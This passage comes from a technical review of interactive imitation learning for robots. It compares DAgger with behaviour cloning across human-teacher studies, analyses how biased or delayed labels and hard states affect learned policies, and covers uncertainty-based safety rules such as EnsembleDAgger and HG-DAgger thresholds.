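The method also needs a planner that can supply correct answers for the calibration drives, and a task with one best solution. If two routes to the ball are equally good, the model may treat a driver's preference for the second as an error. Schrum and colleagues add that a person's habits may change over periods longer than the single session they studied. Most of their participants were students in their early twenties.

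### Why the two studies disagree

Plain DAgger did better than cloning in this study. The DAgger car finished about 12% closer to the ball on average (p = .01). Judging by the ratios above, it also reached the ball about a quarter more often, though the paper reports no significance test for that comparison. The workload people reported did not differ detectably (p = .87). In Berkeley, by contrast, DAgger's success rate was a third lower than cloning's.

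| | Laskey and colleagues | Schrum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who taught both ways | 10 | 42 |
| Task | Push a block clear with a two-joint arm | Steer a simulated car to a ball |
| Demonstrations before the first correction | 20 | 1 |
| Retraining on corrections | After every 20 attempts | After every attempt |
| Device for demonstrating | Game controller | Steering wheel |
| Device for labelling | Mouse, on half-speed video | Steering wheel, while the car drives |
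| Main measure | Success of the final policy on 30 new arrangements | Final distance from the ball, averaged over training |
| Better result | Cloning | DAgger |

The labelling device seems the most likely single cause. In the simulator, people labelled with the same wheel they had driven with and gave only one number. In the Berkeley experiment, they switched from a controller to a mouse and had to give two numbers. The follow-up showed that the mouse tool distorted commands even when the right answer was visible. Labels given live on a steering wheel arrive late, but the drivers' labels were apparently still good enough to be useful.

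The amount of data at the start probably mattered too. A policy cloned from one drive will leave the demonstrated path almost immediately, so even inaccurate labels from off that path are valuable. A policy trained on 20 demonstrations has less to gain from them. The cars also got a new policy after every attempt, while the Berkeley robot made its last 20 attempts with a policy that had learned from only one batch of corrections.

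The situations people had to label also differed. The attempt ended when the car hit an obstacle, so nobody had to label the complicated manoeuvre of backing away. A car pointing the wrong way usually just needs more steering towards the ball, which drivers do all the time. The Berkeley students had to label the way back from wherever the arm had drifted.

The two main measures also differ, because learning early improves an average over the whole of training but not the result of a test of the final policy. The Berkeley policies had to handle new arrangements of blocks, while the cars kept attempting the drive they were training on.

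One possible explanation can be ruled out, which is that the simulator study used an unusually weak form of cloning. It was stronger than the usual form, because people watched the cloned car drive after each round before they gave the next demonstration. Zang, Tian and colleagues, in *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration*, found in 2010 that people who can interact with a learner give better demonstrations, partly because they adapt to how it performs. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measured how much this can help. They had 30 people with no background in robotics guide a small arm through a maze by hand, and scored each person by the share of starting points from which the robot then succeeded, divided by the number of demonstrations. The median score was 7.6% for people who taught blind. It was 13.4% when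 they saw a map, after each demonstration, of where the robot would succeed and fail. (The paper calls this an improvement of about 180%, but it is an increase of about three quarters.)

How well people teach also depends on what they see of the learner. In Sena and Howard's second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a robot to pick plants from a tray with 100 positions. Those who saw the robot try five well-spread positions after every demonstration scored 23.5%. Those who chose what the robot should try scored 15.3%, not far above the 12.8% of those who saw nothing until they had finished. The drivers in the simulator probably got some of this benefit, since there was only one drive to watch and they had no choice to make, but DAgger still did better.

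Sena and Howard's study shows that novices are bad at choosing what to demonstrate, which is a reason to doubt cloning as much as DAgger. The 2021 pilot paper cites the study as evidence that DAgger does badly because humans give poor feedback. The study doesn't support that claim, because all its participants gave demonstrations and none labelled states that the robot had got into.

### The value of the learner's states with perfect labels

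In both studies, the effect of the learner's states is mixed with the effect of errors in the human labels. An experiment can separate the two by using a program as the teacher, because the program labels every state equally well. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports a carefully controlled experiment of this kind. A policy cloned from 26,373 labels, all from trajectories that the teacher controlled, retrieved the object in 66.7% of 511 test scenes. When the data included states that the learner had visited, the success rate was 87.8% with the same number of labels and the same amount of training. Giving the cloned policy more than four times as many labels raised its success rate to only 78.8%.

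With a reliable teacher, the choice of states alone added 21 percentage points on that task. In Berkeley, with human teachers, using the learner's states came with a loss of 20 points. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the effect of human error, because the tasks, robots and amounts of data all differed. But the comparison shows why using the learner's states can help or hurt in a study with human teachers. The benefit of those states depends on the task, and human errors reduce it. In the driving simulator, there was still a gain despite the errors, and it grew considerably once a model had removed some of them.

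### Other studies with human teachers

*A User Study on Learning from Human Demonstration* (Packard and Ontañón, 2018) compared DAgger with SALT, a form of robot-gated takeover. Twenty people, most of them computer science students, taught a program to solve a small logic puzzle. Under DAgger, they entered a move for every position, but the program sometimes made its own move instead of theirs. Under SALT, five small models each chose a move. When their choices differed, the person took over until they matched again.

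The program learned slowly under SALT and hardly at all under DAgger, where its score even seemed to fall during training. DAgger's poor result can't be attributed to the human teachers, because Packard and Ontañón mention that the same thing had happened in their earlier tests with a program as the teacher. They suspect that the way the puzzle was presented to the learner made the problem too hard for it.

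The observations of the teachers are more useful. Participants found it jarring to enter a move and end up in an unexpected position, and many felt that DAgger wasn't listening to them even though they knew it was. They rated the mental effort of training DAgger at 4.65 out of 5, against 2.75 for SALT. Nothing in the puzzle moves between turns, so late reactions can't have been the problem. Fourteen of the 20 stopped training DAgger because they thought it wasn't learning, after an average of fewer than 8 puzzles, compared with almost 13 for SALT. The teachers also made moves that were correct but inconsistent, such as filling a row from left to right one time and from right to left the next. A learner that tries to predict a single next move will count one of these as a mistake.

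A smaller piece of evidence for DAgger comes from *Sample-efficient Online Learning in a Physical Environment*, a master's thesis by Liivak (2020), who trained radio-controlled cars with a human driver using a steering wheel, pedals and the car's video feed. Further training with DAgger clearly improved on plain supervised learning, and the final car drove five laps on average before it needed help. DAgger added to the original training data, so the improved car also had more labels to learn from. But the result agrees with the simulator study that human labels can be good enough when someone steers with a familiar wheel.

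### Good and bad learners get different corrections

A learner's performance also affects how people correct it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could grab the arm at any time and guide it to the right place. Each saw 64 attempts by either a poor robot, which would have got 25% right without help, or a good one, which would have got 75% right. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them. In fact it followed fixed paths, so the researchers knew which attempts needed a correction.

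People failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's errors and 2.8% of the good robot's. But they stepped in on only 2.0% of the attempts that the poor robot would have completed correctly, compared with 9.8% for the good robot. Over a session, that comes to about five missed errors and less than one needless correction with the poor robot, and about five needless corrections and less than one missed error with the good one.

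Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse because they thought people would trust the good robot and let its mistakes pass. They now suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is obviously about to fail. Tiredness could also explain the result, since the poor robot needed three times as many corrections. But people missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second, and tiredness should have had the opposite effect.

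If the same pattern holds for a robot that learns, its early training data will lack needed corrections and its later data will contain unnecessary ones. This is an extrapolation, because Wang and colleagues compared different people watching different robots, and no robot improved during the experiment. They consider missing corrections worse, because a method that treats the absence of a correction as approval will learn the error as correct behaviour. An unnecessary correction still ends in the right place.

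They also found that more physical effort went with more precise placement of the arm, but only weakly. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses a larger dataset from a similar set-up, with 120 people, 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. The corrections began at all stages of the robot's movement, so their timing does not depend only on how close the robot is to its target.

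### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies directly tests whether the same person labels worse in the learner's states than in their own, which the argument about DAgger depends on. The Berkeley students worked with both kinds of state, but they used a different device for each, and there was no independent record of the correct commands. Schrum and colleagues' participants also labelled the drives of the cars they were teaching, but the correct commands were available only for the calibration drives, which the experimenters had prepared. The calibration drives included good and bad ones, so the data might show whether people label worse when the car is in trouble, but the published improvements are averages over all of them. Packard and Ontañón compared two methods, not two kinds of state, and Wang and colleagues' robot always followed fixed paths.

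A direct test could be built from existing parts. A person could drive the simulated car several times, then label recordings of those drives and of a learner's drives with the same steering wheel and at the same speed. The planner could then score both sets of labels. If the errors were equally large, the problem would be labelling without controlling the car, and a better interface or a model of the person's habits might fix most of it. If the errors were much larger on the learner's drives, people would need practice in recovering from situations they normally avoid, or the robot would have to stay out of those situations.

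## How wrong labels and hard states affect the learned policy

Random errors in a pilot's labels largely cancel with enough data, but if the pilot always turns too hard, the learner will copy that. Training on the states the learner reaches can also harm the policy, even when every label is right, because the policy may be too simple to match the labels in all of those states.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

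Say that a* is the correct command in some state and that the pilot's label is

y = a* + b + e,

where b is a constant bias and e is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Training with squared loss pulls the policy towards the average label for that state. With n independent labels, the expected squared error of that average is

b² + σ²/n.

More data shrinks only the second term. The table uses invented figures to show the typical error (the square root of this sum) for a pilot whose noise is 0.2 metres per second, with and without a habit of steering 0.1 metres per second too far.

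| Labels | Noise only | Noise and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

A drone never sees the same image 100 times, but regression pools similar images, so roughly the same thing happens.

A lag is also systematic, but its effect is concentrated in a few states. Suppose the correct command jumps from 0 to 1 metre per second when a trunk is 3 metres away. At the drone's top speed, a pilot who reacts 0.4 seconds late gives that command 0.6 metres too late, so a policy that fits the labels perfectly will start turning only 2.4 metres from the trunk. The average error looks small because only 2% of the labels on a 30-metre flight past one tree are wrong, but those labels all come just before the turn.

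Random variation in the delay doesn't cancel out either. If the delay is 0.2 seconds half the time and 0.6 seconds the other half, then between 2.7 and 2.1 metres half the labels are 0 and half are 1. The policy learns to output 0.5 there, which is half of a full turn.

Squared loss can produce a bad policy even when every label is correct. If a tree is directly ahead and the pilot steers left half the time and right half the time, a learner trained with squared loss averages the two commands and flies straight into the tree. A learner that picks the most common command would steer left or right.

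### Random labels in a grid world

Laskey and colleagues used 100 simulated grid worlds, each 15 by 15 cells, to test the effect of random errors. In each world, one goal cell was worth 10 points, and 8% of the cells (about 18) carried a 10-point penalty. The robot could move in four directions or stay put, and with probability 0.16 it landed in a different neighbouring cell from the one it was aiming for. Each attempt lasted 30 steps. The simulated supervisor had calculated the best action for every cell, and DAgger started from a single demonstration.

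With a linear classifier, which could not represent the supervisor's choices, DAgger beat cloning, but neither matched the supervisor's score. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, both methods matched it equally fast. Laskey and colleagues then kept the deep trees but gave each of the supervisor's labels a 0.3 probability of being replaced by a random one. Both methods needed more data, but they still reached the supervisor's score at similar rates to each other.

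The noise was easy to overcome because the correct action was still the clear majority label. If the random choice covers all five actions, the computer records the correct one 76% of the time and each wrong one 6% of the time. A tree trained on enough labels for a cell will learn the correct action. People don't make random errors like these. Someone who labels every "backward" cell "left" makes the wrong action the majority label, and more labels from the same person won't change that.

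Two features of the grid worlds probably helped cloning tie. A tree 100 levels deep can store a separate action for each of the 225 cells, which no policy can do for every possible camera image. The robot also slipped about five times per demonstration (30 × 0.16), so the demonstrations already included recoveries.

The noise also affected only the recorded labels, while the supervisor's own moves stayed correct. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, study experts whose feedback is noisy and prove that the number of demonstrations cloning needs may then grow exponentially with the length of the task. Interactive queries avoid this. Suppose, for example, that a task takes 30 correct actions in a row and one mistake ends the attempt. An expert who acts correctly 76% of the time finishes about one attempt in 3,800, so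 the demonstrations almost never show the last steps. An interactive learner that has worked out the expert's most common answer for each early step can reach the later steps reliably and ask what to do there.

This is an advantage for interactive methods, but it depends on the expert usually being right. Sekhari and colleagues describe an expert's confidence by a margin, the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. The margin is 70 percentage points in every cell of the grid worlds, whereas their theory more realistically lets it vary from state to state. But the learner's target is the expert's most likely answer, so the theory treats the expert's habitual mistakes as correct.

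### Corrections from real operators

Recent robot experiments suggest that errors in people's corrections don't simply average out. The operators in these experiments took over control of the robot, so they could at least see the effect of each command.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people familiar with remote control supervise a simulated arm on three tasks. Each action's score compared the number of steps to the goal after it with the number after the best action in the same state, so 1 is perfect and higher is worse. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from success at the end than at the start.

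The score compares actions in the same state, so it partly accounts for corrections starting from bad positions. But it relied on a trained policy's estimates, which are probably least reliable in unusual positions. It may also have penalized people for choosing a different but workable grasp.

To see how much the quality of corrections matters, Teegavarapu and colleagues also trained learners with simulated supervisors of varying skill. The less skilled ones were policies saved partway through training. HG-DAgger, the human-gated method from Kelly and colleagues, was competitive with the other methods when the supervisor always succeeded at the task, but it fell behind as the supervisors got worse. A partly trained policy tends to repeat its mistakes, so it resembles a struggling person more closely than randomised labels do.

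Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, saw a similar decline with human operators and real robots. One task was to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, which took even the operators a long time. HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, but its success rate fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. If the errors in the corrections had been independent noise, more data should have helped. The decline suggests the errors had a pattern, although a changing mix of training states could also have contributed.

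The same researchers compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. After an hour, HG-DAgger succeeded about 63% of the time, averaged across the two operators, with a lower confidence limit of 40%. Their own method, SiLRI, succeeded about 74% of the time and varied less. Two operators are too few to show how much skill matters.

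SiLRI combines imitation with a reward for finishing the task. It estimates the average and the spread of the operator's commands in each state. It keeps the policy close to the average where the spread is small and gives the reward more influence where the spread is large. In the knot task, operators were consistent when picking up the knot and inconsistent where the task required precision. But consistent commands can still be wrong. If an operator is always late by the same amount, the spread is small, and SiLRI will keep the policy close to the late commands.

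Q-OIL uses corrections as hints about what to try. The learner gets a small bonus for corrected actions, and this bonus matters less as corrections become rarer, so the task's reward increasingly determines what it learns. Both methods can therefore overcome an operator's mistakes, but they need a reliable signal of success. Plain DAgger has no such signal and can learn only from the labels.

### Hard states with perfect labels

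DAgger can also learn a poor policy when the supervisor makes no mistakes. Ross and colleagues write ε_N for the average error of the best policy of the chosen type on all the states collected over N rounds. For the best policy DAgger produces, the linear bound on the extra cost, uTε, becomes uTε_N plus a constant. DAgger is therefore guaranteed to do about as well as that type of policy can on those states. If the states are hard to fit, ε_N is large and the guarantee is weak.

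Leaving out the constant, this bound is better than cloning's T²ε only when ε_N is less than (T/u)ε. For the drone flight with T = 600 and u = 5, T/u is 120. Suppose a simple policy fits the pilot's own flights with an error of 0.0001 but can't get below 0.02 on the learner's flights. The bound on the extra cost is then 36 for cloning and 60 for DAgger. Both are worst cases, but they show that collecting hard states can raise the policy's error enough to make DAgger's bound worse than cloning's.

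Laskey and colleagues built an example in which DAgger has this problem. A point-like robot starts at (−15, −10) and has to reach the origin within 35 steps by applying forces. Its mass is 1 everywhere except in a region where both coordinates exceed 12, where it is 4. That region is beyond the goal, so a competent driver never enters it. The simulated supervisor uses a different linear rule for each mass and gives the right force in both places, but the learner can use only one linear rule.

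Over 200 trials, cloning converged to the supervisor's performance because its data came only from the first region, where one rule was enough. DAgger did not, because its early policies took the robot into the heavy region, and the labels from there worsened the fit everywhere else.

A one-dimensional version with invented numbers shows how a few labels can do this. Let the correct force be 1 times the distance to the goal in the ordinary region and 2 times the distance in the heavy one. The data contain 90 labels at distance 5 and 10 labels at distance 15. Least squares weights each label by the square of its distance, so the best single multiplier is

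(90 × 5² × 1 + 10 × 15² × 2) / (90 × 5² + 10 × 15²) = 1.5.

The heavy region supplied a tenth of the labels but gets half the weight. Although every label was correct, the learner now pushes 50% too hard in the region that matters and 25% too weakly in the other.

DAgger helped a simple learner in the grid worlds but hurt one here, probably because the two policies differed in whether they could fit the supervisor's own route. The linear classifier in the grid worlds couldn't, so it was going to stray and needed labels for the states it would reach. The linear rule for the point robot could fit the route perfectly, and the extra states only made the learned policy worse.

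### A tree in which DAgger gets stuck

Laskey and colleagues also prove that DAgger can settle permanently on the wrong policy, even with unlimited data. In their proof, a robot starts at the top of a small tree and chooses left (L) or right (R) three times on the way down.

- The supervisor's label is L at the top, L everywhere in the left half and R everywhere in the right half.
- If the robot chooses R at the top, it always enters the right half. If it chooses L, it enters the left half with probability 3/4 and slips into the right half with probability 1/4.
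- The learner has only two possible policies, "always L" and "always R". Training counts all the labels and picks whichever letter is in the majority.

"Always L" is the better policy. It disagrees with the supervisor twice after a slip and never otherwise, averaging 0.5 disagreements per attempt. "Always R" disagrees once in every attempt, at the top.

Cloning finds the better policy. Three quarters of the supervisor's demonstrations produce the labels L, L, L and one quarter produce L, R, R. The average demonstration therefore has 2.5 Ls and 0.5 Rs, so with enough demonstrations L is certain to win the vote.

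DAgger starts from a limited number of demonstrations, m. If k of them contained a slip, the data contain 2k R labels and 3m − 2k L labels, so R is in the majority when k is more than three quarters of m. In that unlucky case, the first policy is "always R". The robot enters the right half on every attempt, and the supervisor correctly labels each attempt L, R, R. Each attempt adds two R labels and one L label, so R stays in the majority however long training continues. Choosing a policy by validation doesn't help, because every policy in the sequence is the same.

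This is consistent with the guarantee from Ross and colleagues. On the data from the right half, "always R" is wrong on a third of the labels and "always L" on two thirds, so DAgger has found the best policy for the states it collected. But the calculation doesn't account for how rarely "always L" would have visited those states. Laskey and colleagues give a more familiar example, a racing car that takes a muddy track instead of a paved road. The driver's labels differ from the car's actions only at the fork and match them all the way along the track, so the car's average error is low even though it loses the race.

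The theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure, c·e⁻ᵐ for some constant c. The chance of a bad start, though, is easy to calculate exactly.

| Initial demonstrations | Chance that the first policy is "always R" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 0.00004% |

Slips in later rounds can also change the majority, so the true probability of failure is higher, but it is still tiny with 20 demonstrations. The Berkeley students gave that many before they began relabelling, so bad luck of this kind is unlikely to explain their results.

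The policy class is also extremely small. A policy that could choose L in one half of the tree and R in the other would make no errors, and DAgger would learn it. Even with only the two constant policies, adding one fresh demonstration for each DAgger attempt would be enough to escape this failure, because each such pair adds 3.5 Ls and 2.5 Rs on average, so L would eventually become the majority again. The theorem shows that DAgger can fail in this way, but gives little evidence of how often it does so in practice.

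### Policies that get worse every round

Another example requires only a slightly wrong first policy, not unlucky demonstrations. In *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, Cheng and Boots (2018) study a family of methods that includes DAgger. Their learner acts twice and must use the same number, x, for both actions. It starts at position 0, and its first action moves it to θx, where θ is a fixed property of the task. The cost is the squared difference between the second action and that position, so x = 0 gives zero cost. The expert's action always equals the current position.

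Let θ = 10 and let the first policy be x = 1. The learner reaches position 10, where the expert's answer is 10, so the next policy is x = 10. That policy reaches position 100, and averaging the two answers gives x = 55. Averaging the first three answers then gives x = 220. The cost, 81x², rises from 81 to about 3.9 million in three rounds, although the expert is always right and the perfect policy is available throughout. If θ is below 1, the same procedure converges to x = 0.

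The classical guarantee also holds here, because it requires only that the sequence contain a good policy, and the first is the best one. But Cheng and Boots point out that practitioners often keep the last policy, since picking the best takes extra test data. They show that regularisation, an added penalty in training, can stabilise the sequence. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar condition, that the robot's trajectories must not change too fast as the policy changes. Its algorithm adapts the regularisation to meet this condition.

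### Large policies and unfamiliar states

A large neural network is much more flexible than a linear rule, but hard states remain a problem when the learner lacks the expert's information or abilities. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, call the resulting error misspecification error, and neither more data nor more computation removes it. For example, a human driver at a junction can read hand gestures that the car's software may not recognise, and a robot may bring a peg to a hole but be unable to insert it without a sense of touch. Li and Zhang's guarantees don't cover such cases, because they assume the expert is one of the policies the learner can represent.

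If the learner can't copy the expert everywhere, it has to learn which mistakes do the most harm, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that this requires practice in the environment. Some of the expert's states are of little use for this practice because the learner can't reach them by itself. For example, a humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point and still be unable to get to that point. For a related method that learns a reward from demonstrations, they prove that it is better to also practise from states reached by good policies that the learner can achieve.

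With a reliable programmed teacher, the states a learner visits can still be very useful for training a modern policy, as in the object-retrieval experiment in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. The first round of corrections produced most of the improvement, bringing success to 87.1%. The next two rounds added about two points each, for a final 90.7%, and the confidence intervals for both gains include zero. The experiment gives no sign that hard states harmed the policy, but the later rounds may not have been worth a human supervisor's time.

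Language models provide evidence of a different weakness, this one in the teacher. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes a solution and a stronger teacher model scores each word or word fragment as a possible next step, which resembles DAgger with a simulated supervisor. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that teachers solve mathematics problems less accurately when they continue a student's unfinished solution than when they start afresh, even when the student has written only a little.

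Ma and colleagues then trained the teacher to finish such solutions correctly. It was 2.55 percentage points better at this than a teacher with similar training on whole problems. Its student averaged 47.65% on eight mathematics benchmarks, against 45.35% for the strongest rival method. The teacher wrote parts of the solutions in both methods, so the difference doesn't come just from letting the teacher take over.

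Training on only the early part of a student's attempt can work almost as well as training on all of it. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, trained students on only the first tenth of the maximum solution length. Average accuracy fell from 54.8% to 53.3% for one pair of models and rose from 73.0% to 74.1% for another, while training time fell by more than 80% for both. The researchers attribute this to noisy feedback late in a solution, where the student has drifted from anything the teacher would write. The early part may also contain most of what the student needs to learn, and the accuracy figures alone can't separate the two explanations.

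## The danger of letting a half-trained robot act

DAgger collects labels in the states the current learner reaches. Early in training the learner performs poorly, so for a drone these states include the moments just before and after it hits a tree. A kart that falls off its track in a video game does no harm, but a real drone may break and a real car may injure someone. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that a person who only labels is never in control and so can't guarantee safety.

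### Keeping the forest drone out of the trees

Ross and colleagues let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing, and they restrained the forest drone with a light tether during training and testing. The first drone weighed only 420 grams and flew at about 1 metre per second, which must also have made crashes less damaging.

The drone needed these precautions even after training. The final policy failed about once every 50 metres in the park and about once every 40 metres in the dense forest, counting every type of obstacle. At those rates, it would have failed about 16 times in the 800 metres of test flights in the park and about 10 times in the 400 metres in the forest.

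DAgger's guarantee concerns the states the learner would reach if nobody interfered, but when a pilot can step in, the data come only from those the pilot considers safe. Ross and colleagues say that the guarantee still holds if the learner can learn a policy that stays inside this safe region. Such a policy never reaches the states missing from the data. If no policy of the chosen type can stay inside, the trained drone will sometimes leave the region with no pilot to save it and no training for what comes next. Cloning has the same problem, and here it occurs in the states where mistakes are most dangerous.

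The forest drone may not have met this condition. Many of its failures in the park came from the camera's narrow view, and a policy can't reliably avoid a tree that its input doesn't show. The pilot's caution matters too. A pilot who always takes over 2 metres from a trunk will prevent more crashes than one who waits until 1 metre, but will leave the policy a smaller region to stay in and no practice within those 2 metres.

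### How small risks add up

Suppose that a half-trained robot would crash in 5% of its runs without help, and that the supervisor prevents 90% of these crashes. The remaining risk is 0.5% per run, which sounds small. Over 200 runs, the chance of at least one crash is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.10)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and the expected number of crashes is one. The table gives the result for other supervisors. All these figures are invented for illustration.

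| Crashes the supervisor prevents | Crash risk per run | Chance of at least one crash in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 99.5% | 0.025% | 5% |

A supervisor who prevents 90% of crashes is not especially careless. The people who watched Wang and colleagues' poorly performing robot missed slightly more than 10% of its errors, although those were misplaced shapes and not crashes. A supervisor who takes over can also still crash. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) used a program as the expert in its driving simulations, and this expert crashed in about 10% of its own drives.

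The calculation assumes that the robot never improves. If its crash risk halves after every 50 runs, the chance of at least one crash falls from 63% to 37%, and the first 50 runs account for more than half of the expected crashes. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a supervisor keeps missing the same kind of crash, the crashes will come in clusters, which makes a training session with no crashes more likely but leaves the average number of crashes the same.

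### Letting the learner act only when it is confident

Other methods use an automatic rule to decide when the learner may act. One of the best known is EnsembleDAgger, by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018). It replaces DAgger's coin toss with two tests, and the learner has to pass both to act.

The learner is an ensemble, which means several neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Where there is plenty of training data, the networks give similar commands. Far from the data, nothing forces them to agree, and their commands spread out. The system uses the average command as the learner's action and the variance of the commands as a measure of doubt. The learner acts only if

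- the variance is at most χ (the doubt rule), and
- the squared difference between the average command and the expert's command is at most τ (the discrepancy rule).

Otherwise, the robot carries out the expert's command. The table shows invented cases for a drone with three networks, χ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1. Negative commands steer left.

| Situation | Networks' commands | Variance | Expert's command | Squared difference | Who acts |
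|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, learner roughly right | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.0003 | 0.60 | 0.01 | Learner |
| Unfamiliar, learner right by luck | −0.60, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Expert |
| Familiar, learner wrong | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.0003 | −0.50 | 1.00 | Expert |

The second row shows why Menda and colleagues added the doubt rule to the discrepancy rule, which they took from an earlier method called SafeDAgger. The right discrepancy limit, τ, depends on the danger. Even a small deviation from the expert's command can cause a crash beside a wall, while a large one may be harmless in open space, so any single value of τ will be too loose in some places and too strict in others. They can't measure the distance to danger directly, so they use familiarity instead. They argue that experts keep away from danger, so a state unlike any in the expert's data is probably closer to it.

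They tested the rules in two simulations, with programs as experts. In the first, the learner had to stabilise a pendulum using a motor of limited strength. A run counted as a failure if the pendulum reached a position from which even the expert couldn't bring it back. With χ = 0.001, the doubt rule had no failures in six rounds of training, repeated 30 times. The discrepancy rule had failures at both limits they tried, and the stricter limit reduced the failures but slowed learning. The discrepancy rule often let the learner act in dangerous regions where its untrained output happened to match the expert's.

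Zero failures in 180 runs is a good result, but the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.7% per run, more than three times the 0.5% in the example above.

The second simulation was HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a two-dimensional world. For the same loss of performance during training, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Combining the rules always improved the shared system's performance during training, but it improved the learner only slightly, and at only one of the settings tested. The paper has no strict definition of safety for this task and uses the running score instead, so the experiment doesn't measure how many accidents the rules prevent.

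### What happened when a person was the expert

EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule requires the expert's command at every step, even while the learner is acting. A program can supply these commands without effort, but a person has to keep steering a robot that may not respond, as in ordinary DAgger.

In *CubeDAgger*, Kobayashi (2025) had a human expert test EnsembleDAgger on a four-legged robot with a net under its body for scooping up balls. Early in each episode, the learner kept control and made wrong movements. The expert worked out that an exaggerated command would exceed the discrepancy limit and force the system to hand over control. This worked, but the robot suddenly carried out the exaggerated command, and the expert couldn't react quickly enough to prevent collisions with the walls. Kobayashi ended the test after one trial because it was so hard on the expert.

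This was only one trial with one setting, and a stricter limit would have given the expert control sooner. In Kobayashi's simulations, though, tightening the discrepancy limit from 1 to 0.1 meant the robot mostly carried out the expert's commands. The robot performed well during training, but the policy it learned was less robust to disturbances.

Kobayashi's own method computes a compromise between the expert's command and those of the ten networks, giving more weight to the expert when the networks are uncertain. The robot therefore doesn't jump from one controller's command to the other's. A human expert completed three 30-minute training sessions this way, and Kobayashi reports that all episodes were safe. The final policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests.

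### A threshold learned from takeovers

Menda and colleagues had no method for choosing χ and τ. Kelly and colleagues found a way to learn a doubt threshold from people with HG-DAgger, which records the ensemble's doubt whenever the driver takes over. It sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these records, because the later ones come from policies closer to the finished one. States with doubt below the threshold make up the estimated safe set.

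To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started a simulated car in states inside and outside this set and let the trained policy drive.

| | Started inside the safe set | Started outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Road departures per kilometre | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Average length of a departure | 1.6 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

Inside the set, the collision rate was about 12 times lower and the rate of road departures about 20 times lower. The doubt measure clearly contains information about danger on this road. But a car that collides every 1.6 kilometres isn't safe in the ordinary sense, so the set is better described as less dangerous.

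The comparison may also make the threshold look better than it is. The starting positions covered a range 12 metres wide, but the two lanes together were only 6 metres wide. If the published range is correct, some cars may have started off the road. It would be correct for the doubt measure to rate those positions as unusual, but that is much easier than telling apart two positions on the road.

Kelly and colleagues also used the threshold to map safe and dangerous areas around a real test car, with simulated obstacles. Across 40 arrangements of obstacles, the learned threshold was close to the best possible value for separating free road from everything else. When it was raised by a fairly small factor, the maps marked dangerous areas as safe.

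These experiments used the threshold to assess a finished policy. During training, the human driver alone decided when to take over, so the results don't show that the threshold makes training safer. Kelly and colleagues suggest using it after training to hand control to a more cautious program when doubt gets too high.

### Unfamiliar states and dangerous states

Both doubt thresholds depend on the assumption that unfamiliar states are dangerous and familiar ones are safe. This is reasonable on a road, where drivers stay away from the edges and from other cars. It fails when the task itself takes the robot close to danger.

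Suppose the only way through a stretch of forest is a narrow gap between two trunks. Every demonstration goes through it, so all the networks give nearly the same command there, and doubt is low. But a steering error that would be harmless elsewhere would break a rotor in the gap. If the drone then flies out over a meadow, which no demonstration covered, doubt is high although there is nothing to hit.

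Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats safety and familiarity as the same thing, and name these "bottleneck" states as a case where that assumption fails. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot that brings a spoon or fork close to a person's mouth. The robot does this at every meal, so the state is familiar but still requires great precision. Familiarity doesn't guarantee success outside bottlenecks either. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) notes that small errors can build up until a cloned policy fails in states well covered by its training data.

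A safety filter can also make a robot too cautious. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested a filter called UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, on a robot arm working near a vase. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared when conditions changed after training. But it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the safety controller kept interrupting and the arm often stalled before finishing the task.

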